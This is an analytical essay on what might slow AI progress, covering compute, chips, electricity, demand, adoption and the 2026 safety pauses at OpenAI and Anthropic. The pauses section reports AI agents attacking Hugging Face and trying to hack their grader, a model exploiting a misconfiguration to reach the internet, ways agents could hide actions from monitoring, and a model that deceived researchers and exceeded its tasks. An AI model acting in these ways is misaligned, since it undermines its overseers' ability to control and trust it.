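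Curtis argued this more fully two months later in *H+ Conference and the Singularity Faster* (2010). He compared AI research to a thousand people writing 200 separate encyclopedias in groups of five instead of working on one together. He wrote that computer vision had more than 200 separate bodies of code "plus countless proprietary ones", and that none had enough contributors. He wanted scientists to share their code and write it in Python.

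In his *Open Letter to Ray Kurzweil* (2010), Curtis claimed that people could have had all the benefits of the singularity years earlier if they had worked together in this way. Kurzweil replied that open and proprietary software would coexist, and asked why people still paid for proprietary products if open ones met all their needs. Curtis answered that something can persist without being good, as starvation does.

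Curtis was right that shared tools are valuable. Most AI researchers now write in Python and use free software such as PyTorch, which came from Meta, one of the dominant companies. But his claim that faster hardware was unnecessary now looks wrong. By the figures given earlier, larger computing budgets account for more than half of recent progress on the ECI, and sharing code would not have funded the chips this required.

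Open-weight models limit how much a closed laboratory can withhold from customers, because they are now about four months behind the best closed models. If every closed laboratory stopped selling its models, customers who could find enough computers to run the open ones would lose only about four months of progress.

The gap could widen if open-weight developers depend on distillation and leading companies restrict access to their models. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek, which releases open-weight models, of distilling OpenAI's models, though nobody outside the companies knows how much restricting access would slow such developers down. The four-month figure covers only released models, so a laboratory that keeps its best model for its own research may be further ahead.

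### Whether concentration has slowed AI so far

There is little sign that the dominance of a few laboratories has slowed progress. The best models have kept improving at a steady or faster pace, and several companies have held the lead at different times. The money has come largely from firms that dominate other markets. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta can pay for data centres with profits from advertising, software and online shopping. Many small companies would have struggled to finance $725 billion of investment in a year.

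Nvidia's prices are a more plausible brake, because its profit comes from money that its customers could have spent on more computing. If chips cost half as much and a laboratory could buy twice as much computing, the ECI relationship between computing and ability implies a gain of 15 × log₁₀ 2, or about 4.5 points, which is three to four months of progress at the current rate. The gain would come only once, unless prices kept falling faster than they otherwise would.

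Even this is probably too high, because a laboratory also has to pay for buildings and electricity. Cheaper chips would also speed up research slightly only if more chips were available. If TSMC's factories were already full, lower prices would just lengthen the queue for the same number of chips.

TSMC's decisions could matter more, since slower growth in chip supply reduces progress every year. If its caution had held the growth of training compute to fourfold a year instead of fivefold, the ECI would have risen about 1.5 points less each year, a slowdown of roughly a tenth from its recent pace. Nobody has shown that TSMC's caution has had an effect of that size, and a competitive chip industry might have been almost as cautious after earlier booms ended in gluts.

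## Satisfied users, comfortable firms and deliberate pauses

Even with strong rivals and enough chips, AI companies would have less reason to build better models if customers were content with the ones they had. A company may also hold back a new product to protect an old one, or decide that going faster is too dangerous.

### When faster computers aren't worth buying

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007), who expected a singularity, imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" that begins when programmers can't make good use of faster computers. Their largest projects fail so badly that the owners abandon them. For example, human air traffic controllers occasionally let aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could bring a dozen to the same point at once. After enough such failures, customers stop asking for better hardware, and manufacturers slow its development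 even though no physical barrier requires it. Materials research stagnates too, partly because it relies on new generations of computers.

Two years earlier, at the computing conference USENIX, Vinge (2005) had proposed a rule that could lead to this outcome: the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. Every tenfold improvement in hardware therefore adds the same amount to that maximum. If hardware is already a thousand times better than at the start, the next tenfold improvement raises the maximum by 33%. The gain falls to 17% if hardware is a million times better, and to 8% if it is a trillion times better. Customers who pay in proportion to effectiveness would have less and less reason to upgrade.

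The ECI follows a similar rule, but demand for chips hasn't levelled off, probably because later ECI points have been worth more to customers than earlier ones. In another 2005 talk, Vinge listed demand falling behind Moore's law as a symptom of a failed singularity, but in 2026 AI companies are waiting for chips.

Vinge also sketched three long-run futures without a singularity. In one, countries again threaten each other with nuclear destruction, and environmental stress makes war more likely. In his "Golden Age", population declines peacefully until everyone can live well. In the "Wheel of Time", disasters repeatedly bring civilisation down and it recovers each time. He found the Wheel of Time more plausible than the Golden Age, but still considered a singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

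### Whether users want the strongest model

Many people don't use the strongest model available to them. Until August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model generally had to pick one from a menu. With GPT-5, ChatGPT began switching to reasoning automatically. Sam Altman wrote on X that month that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose after the change from less than 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the $20 Plus plan.

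The increase suggests that the menu had put people off, so the earlier figures understate how many could benefit from reasoning. Slower answers and usage limits may also have discouraged them. Even after the change, about three-quarters of Plus subscribers didn't use reasoning on a given day, and most of their requests probably didn't need it.

Some users preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o at the launch of GPT-5, so many people complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. By January 2026, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

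Casual users have little influence on the development of frontier models, because most would pay little for a chatbot, while firms spend heavily on coding agents. Demand for stronger models could keep growing even if most people had all the help they wanted with recipes and emails.

Cheaper or more convenient models might still become more profitable to sell than more capable ones. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that the biggest and most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. OpenAI's marketing in November partly supports this. *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the company promoted GPT-6.2 Astra for producing documents that "read less like AI" and for beating Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. But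 OpenAI also advertised it as its most capable model for complex projects, so capability is still a selling point.

### Google's unreleased chatbots

Google had the technology for a chatbot years before it offered one to the public. Its researchers introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani and colleagues, 2017). Google described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and a more advanced one, LaMDA, in May 2021, but released neither as a public product. Two of the researchers behind them, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pushed for a release, then left in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI.

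Arrow's replacement effect would predict this delay. Google's search business brought in $162 billion in 2022, mostly from advertising, and a chatbot that gives one direct answer leaves less room for adverts. A chatbot also costs more to run. John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told Reuters in 2023 that an exchange with a chatbot probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search.

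Google's executives gave a different reason for the delay. In December 2022, according to CNBC, they told staff that a chatbot's mistakes would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. The risk was real. A February 2023 advert for Google's chatbot Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day. Both motives were reasons to delay, so we can't tell from the delay how much each mattered.

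Competition ended the delay. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks Google's management declared a "code red", according to the New York Times. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March 2023, 16 weeks after ChatGPT's launch.

Google's caution slowed the public use of chatbots more than it slowed progress at the frontier, and it held chatbots back only until another firm released one. Google had published the transformer design, which OpenAI used for its own models, and it kept training larger models itself. Progress elsewhere might have been slower if Google had kept the design secret.

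### Complacency and slow adoption

In *The Complacent Class* (2017), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that Americans had become less willing to accept change. They moved between states about half as often as in the decades after the Second World War, and started fewer businesses relative to the number of existing ones. They also used technology to find partners, neighbours and music that already suited them. Each choice may be sensible for the individual, but together they make the economy less dynamic. Cowen thought this stability would eventually end, because a society that keeps avoiding small changes becomes worse at coping with large ones.

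In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to expect AI to spread slowly. They distinguish better AI methods from the products companies build with them, and both from the changes people must make before the products are useful. Factories gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came when owners redesigned factories around many small motors and retrained their workers, which took about four decades. On this account, most of a technology's benefits can take decades to arrive even when people are eager for it.

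Narayanan and Kapoor expect even longer delays where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed well in its developer's tests. When researchers tested it independently at a hospital, it missed two-thirds of the cases.

Adoption figures fit their account better than Cowen's. The share of US firms telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, an increase that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. At that rate of half a percentage point a month, AI would take almost five years to reach half of all firms, or about three and a half if adoption follows an S-curve.

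*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Complacent managers would be unlikely to adopt agents so quickly. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this if firms had bought the tools before reorganising their work. The share could also have stayed flat because competition forced firms to pass the gains on to customers.

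#### Whether slow adoption slows the frontier

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow adoption can hold back AI development when developers need to learn from real use. A self-driving car company learns about rare hazards partly by putting cars on the road, but it can't safely deploy thousands until they drive fairly well. Medical AI may face a similar limit. Mathematics and much of programming do not, because a computer can check answers without anyone putting them to real use.

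Slow adoption also reduces the money available for training. But revenue depends on how much each customer uses as well as on the number of customers. The software company with the doubling target would count as one adopter in the Census figure throughout, even though its AI spending per developer rose sharply.

Adoption within the laboratories themselves matters most for the speed of AI research. If a few thousand researchers there reorganise their work around AI, research can speed up while most hospitals and law firms change very little. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore holds back AI's economic effects much more than it holds back frontier research, unless slow sales cause investors to lose confidence.

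### The pauses of 2026

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Over the following months, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed several kinds of work. The table also includes an earlier delay at Anthropic.

| What the company held back | When | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's release of Mythos | From February 2026 to June | About four months |
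| OpenAI's reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) of its latest models before release | August | Two weeks |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Summer | Several weeks |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models | Until 1 October | 11 days |
| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Due in October | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic's main training run for its next model | From November to January or later | At least six weeks |

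OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared August to a yellow-flag period in a motor race, when all drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He conceded that the comparison was imperfect because the laboratories had no formal agreement.

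OpenAI stopped training its strongest models again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Before resuming, OpenAI moved training into offline environments and had teams of agents try to break out of them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what the agents found, including new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that engineers had meant to isolate.

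OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws. In an earlier pilot review, METR and the research organisation Redwood Research had also found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. They had not verified OpenAI's fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for related reasons. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. GPT-6.2 Astra followed about seven weeks later, so customers got an improved Astra at most that much later than planned.

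#### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic says its latest delay was a precaution, not a response to any incident. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic wants to make its models more reliable and better protect their weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

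Smaller research projects are continuing, and Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. The company has also postponed the general release of some finished models, but it announced two others, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

At the recent pace of 16 ECI points a year, a company that made no progress for six weeks would fall about 1.8 points behind where it would otherwise have been. An 11-day stop would put it half a point behind. Both figures are upper limits, because other research continued during these pauses. Still, a leading model typically holds first place for seven weeks, so a six-week pause could affect Anthropic more than the whole field.

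Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions whether the delay means much, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training begins. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. The article accepts that there probably was some delay, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Products ready for sale still came out on time, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

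The earlier delay to Mythos is better evidence that Anthropic will accept a commercial disadvantage. Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

### From pauses to speed limits

In September, Amodei (2026) adopted the slogan "pacing the frontier" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. People were already using it to mean slowing the development of the strongest models without halting it, and employees of frontier laboratories also wrote an open letter on the subject. Amodei thought the pause campaigners demanded in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous behaviour from the models of the time. Current models do deceive people and carry out attacks, so researchers can study how to prevent this. He thought an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

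He proposed that laboratories give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, that companies and democratic governments agree on common limits, and that they then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step. Without outside access of this kind, a competitor has no good way to know whether a pause is real.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, but proposed a law to slow the development of frontier AI. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes two of the law's provisions. A regulator could block a model that passed a set level of ability without matching improvements in safety. Laboratories would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop its successors, except for safety work. Amodei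 did not give values for the thresholds.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the wait, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. A fixed wait has little effect while new models take months to build, but it would matter much more if AI made development very fast:

| Time to build and test each model | Models a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
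|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19 | 3.8 |

A strict 14-day wait would set a minimum time between generations, which by Ord's argument rules out infinite growth, but it would still allow up to 26 generations a year. If each generation doubled ability, the total gain in a year would be about 67-million-fold. A 90-day wait would allow at most four generations, for a 16-fold gain. The rule would also have to cover repeated small updates, or a laboratory could keep improving one model without ever having to wait.

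OpenAI's proposal *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests for the thresholds, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

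Perplexity is easy to measure, but a limit based mainly on it could miss some of the gains from reasoning training, because learning by trial and error can make a model much better at solving problems without improving its predictions of ordinary text. OpenAI has promised to publish its perplexity progress, which would give rivals and regulators at least one number to compare.

#### Whether moderate slowing is enough

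Amodei thinks good choices can make the risks very small. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, disagrees with him about how long this would take and thinks it would take many years. Amodei estimates that the United States is generally only six to twelve months ahead of China, so if Lifland is right, the necessary slowdown probably requires an agreement with China. Lifland wants American laboratories to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show that they are serious, and to resume slowly only if negotiations fail.

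Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's wider strategy of staying ahead so that rivals copy its safety practices. He argues that rivals will also copy its speed, and that Anthropic's standards are still far too low. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but says that a leader has more influence over the others. He says rivals adopt a safety practice once several job candidates tell them that they chose Anthropic because of it. That might work for practices that require little sacrifice, but a long pause would set a rival back much more than losing a few recruits would.

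Governments have so far done little to help slow AI development. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls and outside auditors but does not limit the speed of progress. Trump vowed at about the same time never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither has agreed to slow down. Pressure for stricter rules was growing in Washington by the end of November, as the balance of power there was about to shift.

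### Useful technologies that people held back

Vinge wrote that there were very good arguments that banning certain kinds of research is futile. Yet people have held back several useful technologies, some for decades.

| Technology | Who held it back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Certain gene-splicing experiments | Molecular biologists, voluntarily, from July 1974 | About seven months |
| Experiments that could make influenza and some coronaviruses more dangerous | The US government, which stopped funding them in October 2014 | About three years |
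| Civil supersonic flight over the United States | US regulators, from 1973 | 52 years, until a presidential order to lift the ban |
| Nuclear power in Germany | German governments, which closed the last reactors in April 2023 | Continuing |
| Babies with edited genes | Laws in dozens of countries | Continuing, with a known breach in 2018 |

The gene-splicing pause is the closest match to what the AI laboratories did in 2026. The biologists stopped because they were unsure of the dangers, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, and agreed on precautions that let most of the work resume. The pause did little to delay the industry. Genentech, one of the first companies to use gene splicing, was founded in 1976, and US regulators approved insulin made with the technique in 1982. OpenAI's September pause also ended once the company had new precautions, though it judged for itself whether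 they were good enough.

The longer-lasting restraints didn't require anyone to let a rival get far ahead. The ban on supersonic flight over the United States applied to foreign airlines too, so it didn't give them an advantage over American ones. Germany could replace nuclear power with other sources and imports. Most couples who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can screen embryos instead of editing them. Even so, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui produced edited babies, and a court sent him to prison.

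A laboratory that stopped improving its models for a year would lose most of its customers to rivals, and a government that stopped might fear for its military position. The 2026 pauses are therefore good evidence that companies will pause for weeks or a few months for safety, but not that they would pause for years without an agreement that binds their competitors. Such an agreement would have to make cheating hard to hide. Inspectors could look for the vast number of chips and large amount of electricity that a frontier training run needs, whereas gene editing can take place in a few rooms.

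## Electricity, chips and other physical limits

A laboratory with eager customers and no wish to pause still needs somewhere to plug in its chips. How much computing it gets from a supply of electricity depends on four quantities:

operations = power × time × operations per joule × utilisation.

A joule is the energy that one watt supplies in one second. Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that goes into useful work. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

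### What one gigawatt can train

Suppose a site draws one gigawatt (a billion watts), cooling included, and trains a single model for 100 days on Nvidia's GB300 chips. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, each chip can do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and draws 2.12 kilowatts, counting its share of cooling and supporting equipment. The site can therefore run about 472,000 chips and gets 1.18 × 10¹² operations from each joule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises engineers to aim for a utilisation above 40%. At 40%, the result is

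10⁹ watts × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds × 1.18 × 10¹² operations per joule × 0.4 ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁷ operations.

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. The site could do a run of that size in about 12 days.

Other reasonable assumptions change the answer substantially. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports measured utilisation of 21% in steady operation, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. Epoch AI allows more power for cooling and other equipment. It puts a site's total power at 2.44 times that of its main chips, or 3.4 kilowatts per GB300. Nvidia's newer Rubin chips do more computation per joule. Nvidia lists 40,000 of them for a 100-megawatt site but doesn't state whether the 100 megawatts include cooling.

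| Assumptions for one gigawatt over 100 days | Operations | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GB300, 40% utilisation | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 8 times |
| GB300, 18% utilisation | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 4 times |
| GB300, 18% utilisation, 3.4 kilowatts per chip | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 2 times |
| Rubin, 40% utilisation | 5.5 × 10²⁷ | 11 times |
| Rubin with 8-bit numbers, 40% utilisation | 2.4 × 10²⁸ | 48 times |

The last row is probably optimistic, because chips that calculate faster also spend more of their time waiting for data.

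Sites of about this size now exist, so a lack of power at a single site probably doesn't explain why nobody has announced a much larger run than Grok 4. Companies may have had better uses for the computing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model but wasn't clearly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5, and that laboratories were putting much of their computing into experiments. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) shows that less than a quarter of OpenAI's spending on research and development computing goes to final training runs. Companies may also have done larger runs that they haven't disclosed.

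### The largest sites and the projections for 2030

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, first in November 2026 with 1,037 megawatts. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The rankings include power for computing equipment but not for cooling, which adds 20 to 40%. Epoch AI infers many figures from permits and satellite images of cooling equipment, and expects about one estimate in five to be off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

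The record power capacity for a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest site now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. That would be a doubling in about 16 months, so growth may be slowing. But big sites can go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a larger one could still overtake Fairwater by then.

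Projections for 2030 differ partly because they measure different things. The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Energy and AI* (2025) models the electricity use of all data centres, starting from industry forecasts of server sales. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the power-industry research institute EPRI and Epoch AI, extrapolates from past growth in AI's power needs, as does Ostrovsky. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives a figure for a single training run if current scaling trends continue. The consultancy Grid Strategies added up US utilities' forecasts, according to Latitude Media (2025).

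| Projection for 2030 | Made in | Method | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres worldwide (IEA) | April 2025 | Model based on server sales | 945 terawatt-hours a year, up from 415 in 2024 |
| US AI data centres (EPRI) | August 2025 | Past growth extended | 50 gigawatts |
| US AI data centres (Ostrovsky) | July 2026 | Past growth extended | 100 gigawatts |
| Data centres' share of the rise in US peak demand (Grid Strategies) | Late 2025 | Sum of utilities' forecasts | About 90 gigawatts |
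| One frontier training run (ITU) | 2025 | Past growth extended | Up to 8 gigawatts |
| One frontier training run (Ostrovsky) | July 2026 | Past growth extended | 10 gigawatts |

The IEA's 945 terawatt-hours equals an average draw of 108 gigawatts for all the world's data centres combined. Ostrovsky projects nearly as much for AI in the United States alone, although that figure is closer to peak demand than to average use. Extending a trend is risky, but 100 gigawatts already implies slower growth than in recent years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* forecast that US sites would use 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Reaching 100 three years later would take two doublings, whereas the industry's needs have recently doubled about once a year.

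Utilities' forecasts can overstate demand. Developers ask several utilities for power before they have customers or money, so the same project can appear more than once. John Wilson of Grid Strategies told Latitude Media that he thought his own firm's data-centre figure was too high. Lovins (2025) recalls a similar mistake in 1999, when the US coal industry claimed that information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020.

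The projections for single training runs are the most demanding. Ostrovsky projects 10 gigawatts for one run, more than the combined total of about 9.1 gigawatts that the five largest sites under construction will have when complete.

### Four ways to run short of power

A data centre can lack electricity because the country doesn't generate enough, the local grid can't deliver it, equipment or permits arrive late, or neighbours object. These problems have different remedies, some of which take much longer than others.

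| Limit | Does it bind now? | Quickest relief |
|---|---|---|
| Total generation | Not in most of the United States | Use spare capacity outside peak hours, then build plants over several years |
| Grid connection at one site | Yes | Generate power on site, in months |
| Equipment and permits | Yes | Pay for scarce stock, then wait years for new factories |
| Public consent | In some places | Move to another county, or offer residents better terms |

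#### Generation

AI uses only a few percent of US electricity, compared with 12% for air conditioning. US generation hasn't grown much in decades, mainly because demand hasn't either, so Ostrovsky thinks supply will probably keep up if demand rises. Still, an extra 100 gigawatts of demand would be close to the 120 gigawatts that all of US industry used on average in 2025.

#### Grid connection

Before a new power plant or data centre can connect, the grid operator has to study how it will change power flows and whether the lines need upgrading. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* identifies the backlog of these studies as the main obstacle. The median power plant's wait for a connection has grown from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months. A company can finish a data centre more than two years before a power plant that applied on the same day gets its connection.

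Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with power. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that the utility AEP stopped connecting new data centres in Ohio because its grid couldn't take the load. Speculative requests lengthen the queues for grid connections, since engineers have to study projects that may never be built.

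#### Equipment and permits

NYU DRI reports that buyers now wait four to five years for a transformer, up from 24 to 30 months before the AI boom. Nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of US data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation. That figure counts projects that will open six months late together with projects that will never open, so it may make the problem look worse than it is. US spending on data-centre construction was also nearly four times its level a year earlier.

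Makers of electrical transformers could expand, but like chipmakers, they are reluctant to build for demand that may not last. China is the largest producer of transformers, so trade restrictions could lengthen delivery times.

#### Public consent

Residents worry about their electricity bills, noise and pollution. The evidence on bills is mixed. Electricity prices in states with many data centres often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025. But in early 2026, wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher than a year earlier, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. The evidence of pollution is clearer in Memphis, where levels of nitrogen dioxide, a gas that aggravates lung disease, spiked after xAI installed gas turbines for its first Colossus site.

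Local opposition can end a project quickly. Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, counted $98 billion in US projects that local opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. But a refusal often moves the computing elsewhere. Microsoft withdrew a plan for a data center in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after residents objected, but continued to build Fairwater in the same county. Local opposition would become a national brake only if it spread to most places with good power connections or led to state or federal limits.

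### Chips and memory

A data centre with plenty of electricity still needs chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Chinese companies have had trouble getting or making advanced chips, partly because of US export controls, so more power stations wouldn't do much to close that gap.

Outside China, chip supply depends on TSMC's factories and a few memory makers. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Micron has said that this memory takes about three times as much silicon wafer as the same amount of ordinary memory, so each extra unit for AI displaces roughly three units for other computers.

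AI servers also use a lot of ordinary memory. By Nvidia's figures, a one-gigawatt site with Rubin chips could hold 300 million gigabytes of the low-power memory used in phones, enough for 25 million phones with 12 gigabytes each. In October 2025 SK Hynix said it had already sold its entire output for 2026, and in December Micron said it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand.

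AI companies can outbid phone makers for memory for a while, but this only redirects existing supply, and new factories take years to build. A memory shortage also costs AI companies more than an electricity shortage does. If memory made up a fifth of the cost of AI computing and its price doubled, the total cost would rise by 20%.

### Electricity as a share of the cost

Doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of AI computing by only about 9%. SemiAnalysis estimates that a large cloud company pays $2.31 an hour to own and run a GB300 chip, including the cost of capital. A commenter on *Actually, Power Plants May Be an AI Training Bottleneck* puts the industrial electricity price in Texas at about $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. At that price, the 2.12 kilowatts the chip draws cost 21 cents an hour.

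Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle data center cost $35 billion and has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity. If its owner writes off that cost over five years, the annual charge is $7 billion. Electricity at full power would add just under $1 billion a year, or 12% of the total.

A company with a fixed budget could therefore buy about 8% less computing if its electricity price doubled. That would lower ability by about 0.6 ECI points, or two weeks of progress, based on the relationship between computing and ability given earlier. The same chip rents for about $5.00 an hour at retail. If that price held and the owner had no other costs, they would break even with electricity at $1.37 per kilowatt-hour, nearly 14 times the Texas price.

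High prices alone are unlikely to stop AI companies from buying power, because they can afford expensive generators that a steel mill or an aluminium smelter could not. Money is less help in getting a permit or a grid connection study, and the companies' funds are limited. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the capital spending of five large cloud companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations within months. Chips and buildings strain their finances far more than electricity does.

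### Ways around a full grid

#### More efficient chips

The energy efficiency of AI chips improves by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months, and the record for power doubles every ten months. Computing capacity therefore grows 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, which also implies that efficiency improves by about 40% a year.

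A company whose power supply has stopped growing can still increase its computing capacity by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. If Nvidia's figures include cooling, going from its GB300 to Rubin would give about 36% more 16-bit operations per joule, or three times as many 8-bit operations. Training compute has grown much faster than that, at about fivefold a year. Without new electricity, computing budgets would therefore grow far more slowly than they have, even with more efficient chips.

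#### Gas and solar on site

xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre into operation in 122 days with gas turbines, and OpenAI's Abilene site also started on its own gas supply. This is the fastest way to avoid the queue for a connection. It is harder to repeat at larger scale, since a gigawatt needs seven times as many turbines, and turbines are themselves in short supply.

Solar panels are easier to get but need a lot of land. The same commenter on *Actually, Power Plants May Be an AI Training Bottleneck* suggested building in the desert and covering a few square kilometres with panels. Panels in a sunny place average about a quarter of their maximum output, so a steady gigawatt needs about four gigawatts of panels, or roughly 100 square kilometres. Three square kilometres would supply about 30 megawatts. The site would also need batteries for the night, and today's batteries usually run down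 after a few hours. Solar is therefore more useful for saving gas during the day than for powering a large site by itself.

#### Training across several sites

No single US power plant can supply a 10-gigawatt training run, because the largest has a capacity of about 7 gigawatts. Epoch AI has described how a company could split such a run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would need about 830 megawatts, and sites of that size already exist.

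The sites would have to keep their copies of the model synchronized. If the model had five trillion parameters at two bytes each, one full exchange of updates would be 10 terabytes. A link that carries 10 terabits a second would take eight seconds to send this, which is tolerable if the sites compute for several minutes between exchanges. Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they resort to spreading training across sites. Spreading it out would reduce the power needed from any one grid connection, but it would require a dozen connections and a dozen sets of permits, and would use the same total electricity.

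#### Flexible demand

Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so most of the time the grid has capacity to spare. Data centres could use it if they agreed to cut back during peak hours. The Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* describes a Duke University study that found room on the existing US grid for very large new loads. Ostrovsky puts the figure at 76 gigawatts if data centres reduce their yearly consumption by 0.25%, equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours.

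Giving up 0.25% of a year's computing is well worth it for a company that would otherwise wait years for a grid connection. Stopping a training run also wastes some time, as the fall in utilisation from 21% to 18% in the *Beam Model Technical Report* shows, but a few planned stops a year should waste much less than frequent restarts. A 2025 Texas law requires large new users to cut their demand during grid emergencies. The main weakness of cutting demand to get connected sooner is that spare national capacity doesn't help a site whose local line is full.

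#### Data centres in orbit

Satellites can get nearly continuous sunlight and need no grid connection. Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025 and planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. A satellite can lose heat only by radiating it away, so a one-gigawatt system would need about a square kilometre of radiators as well as several square kilometres of solar panels.

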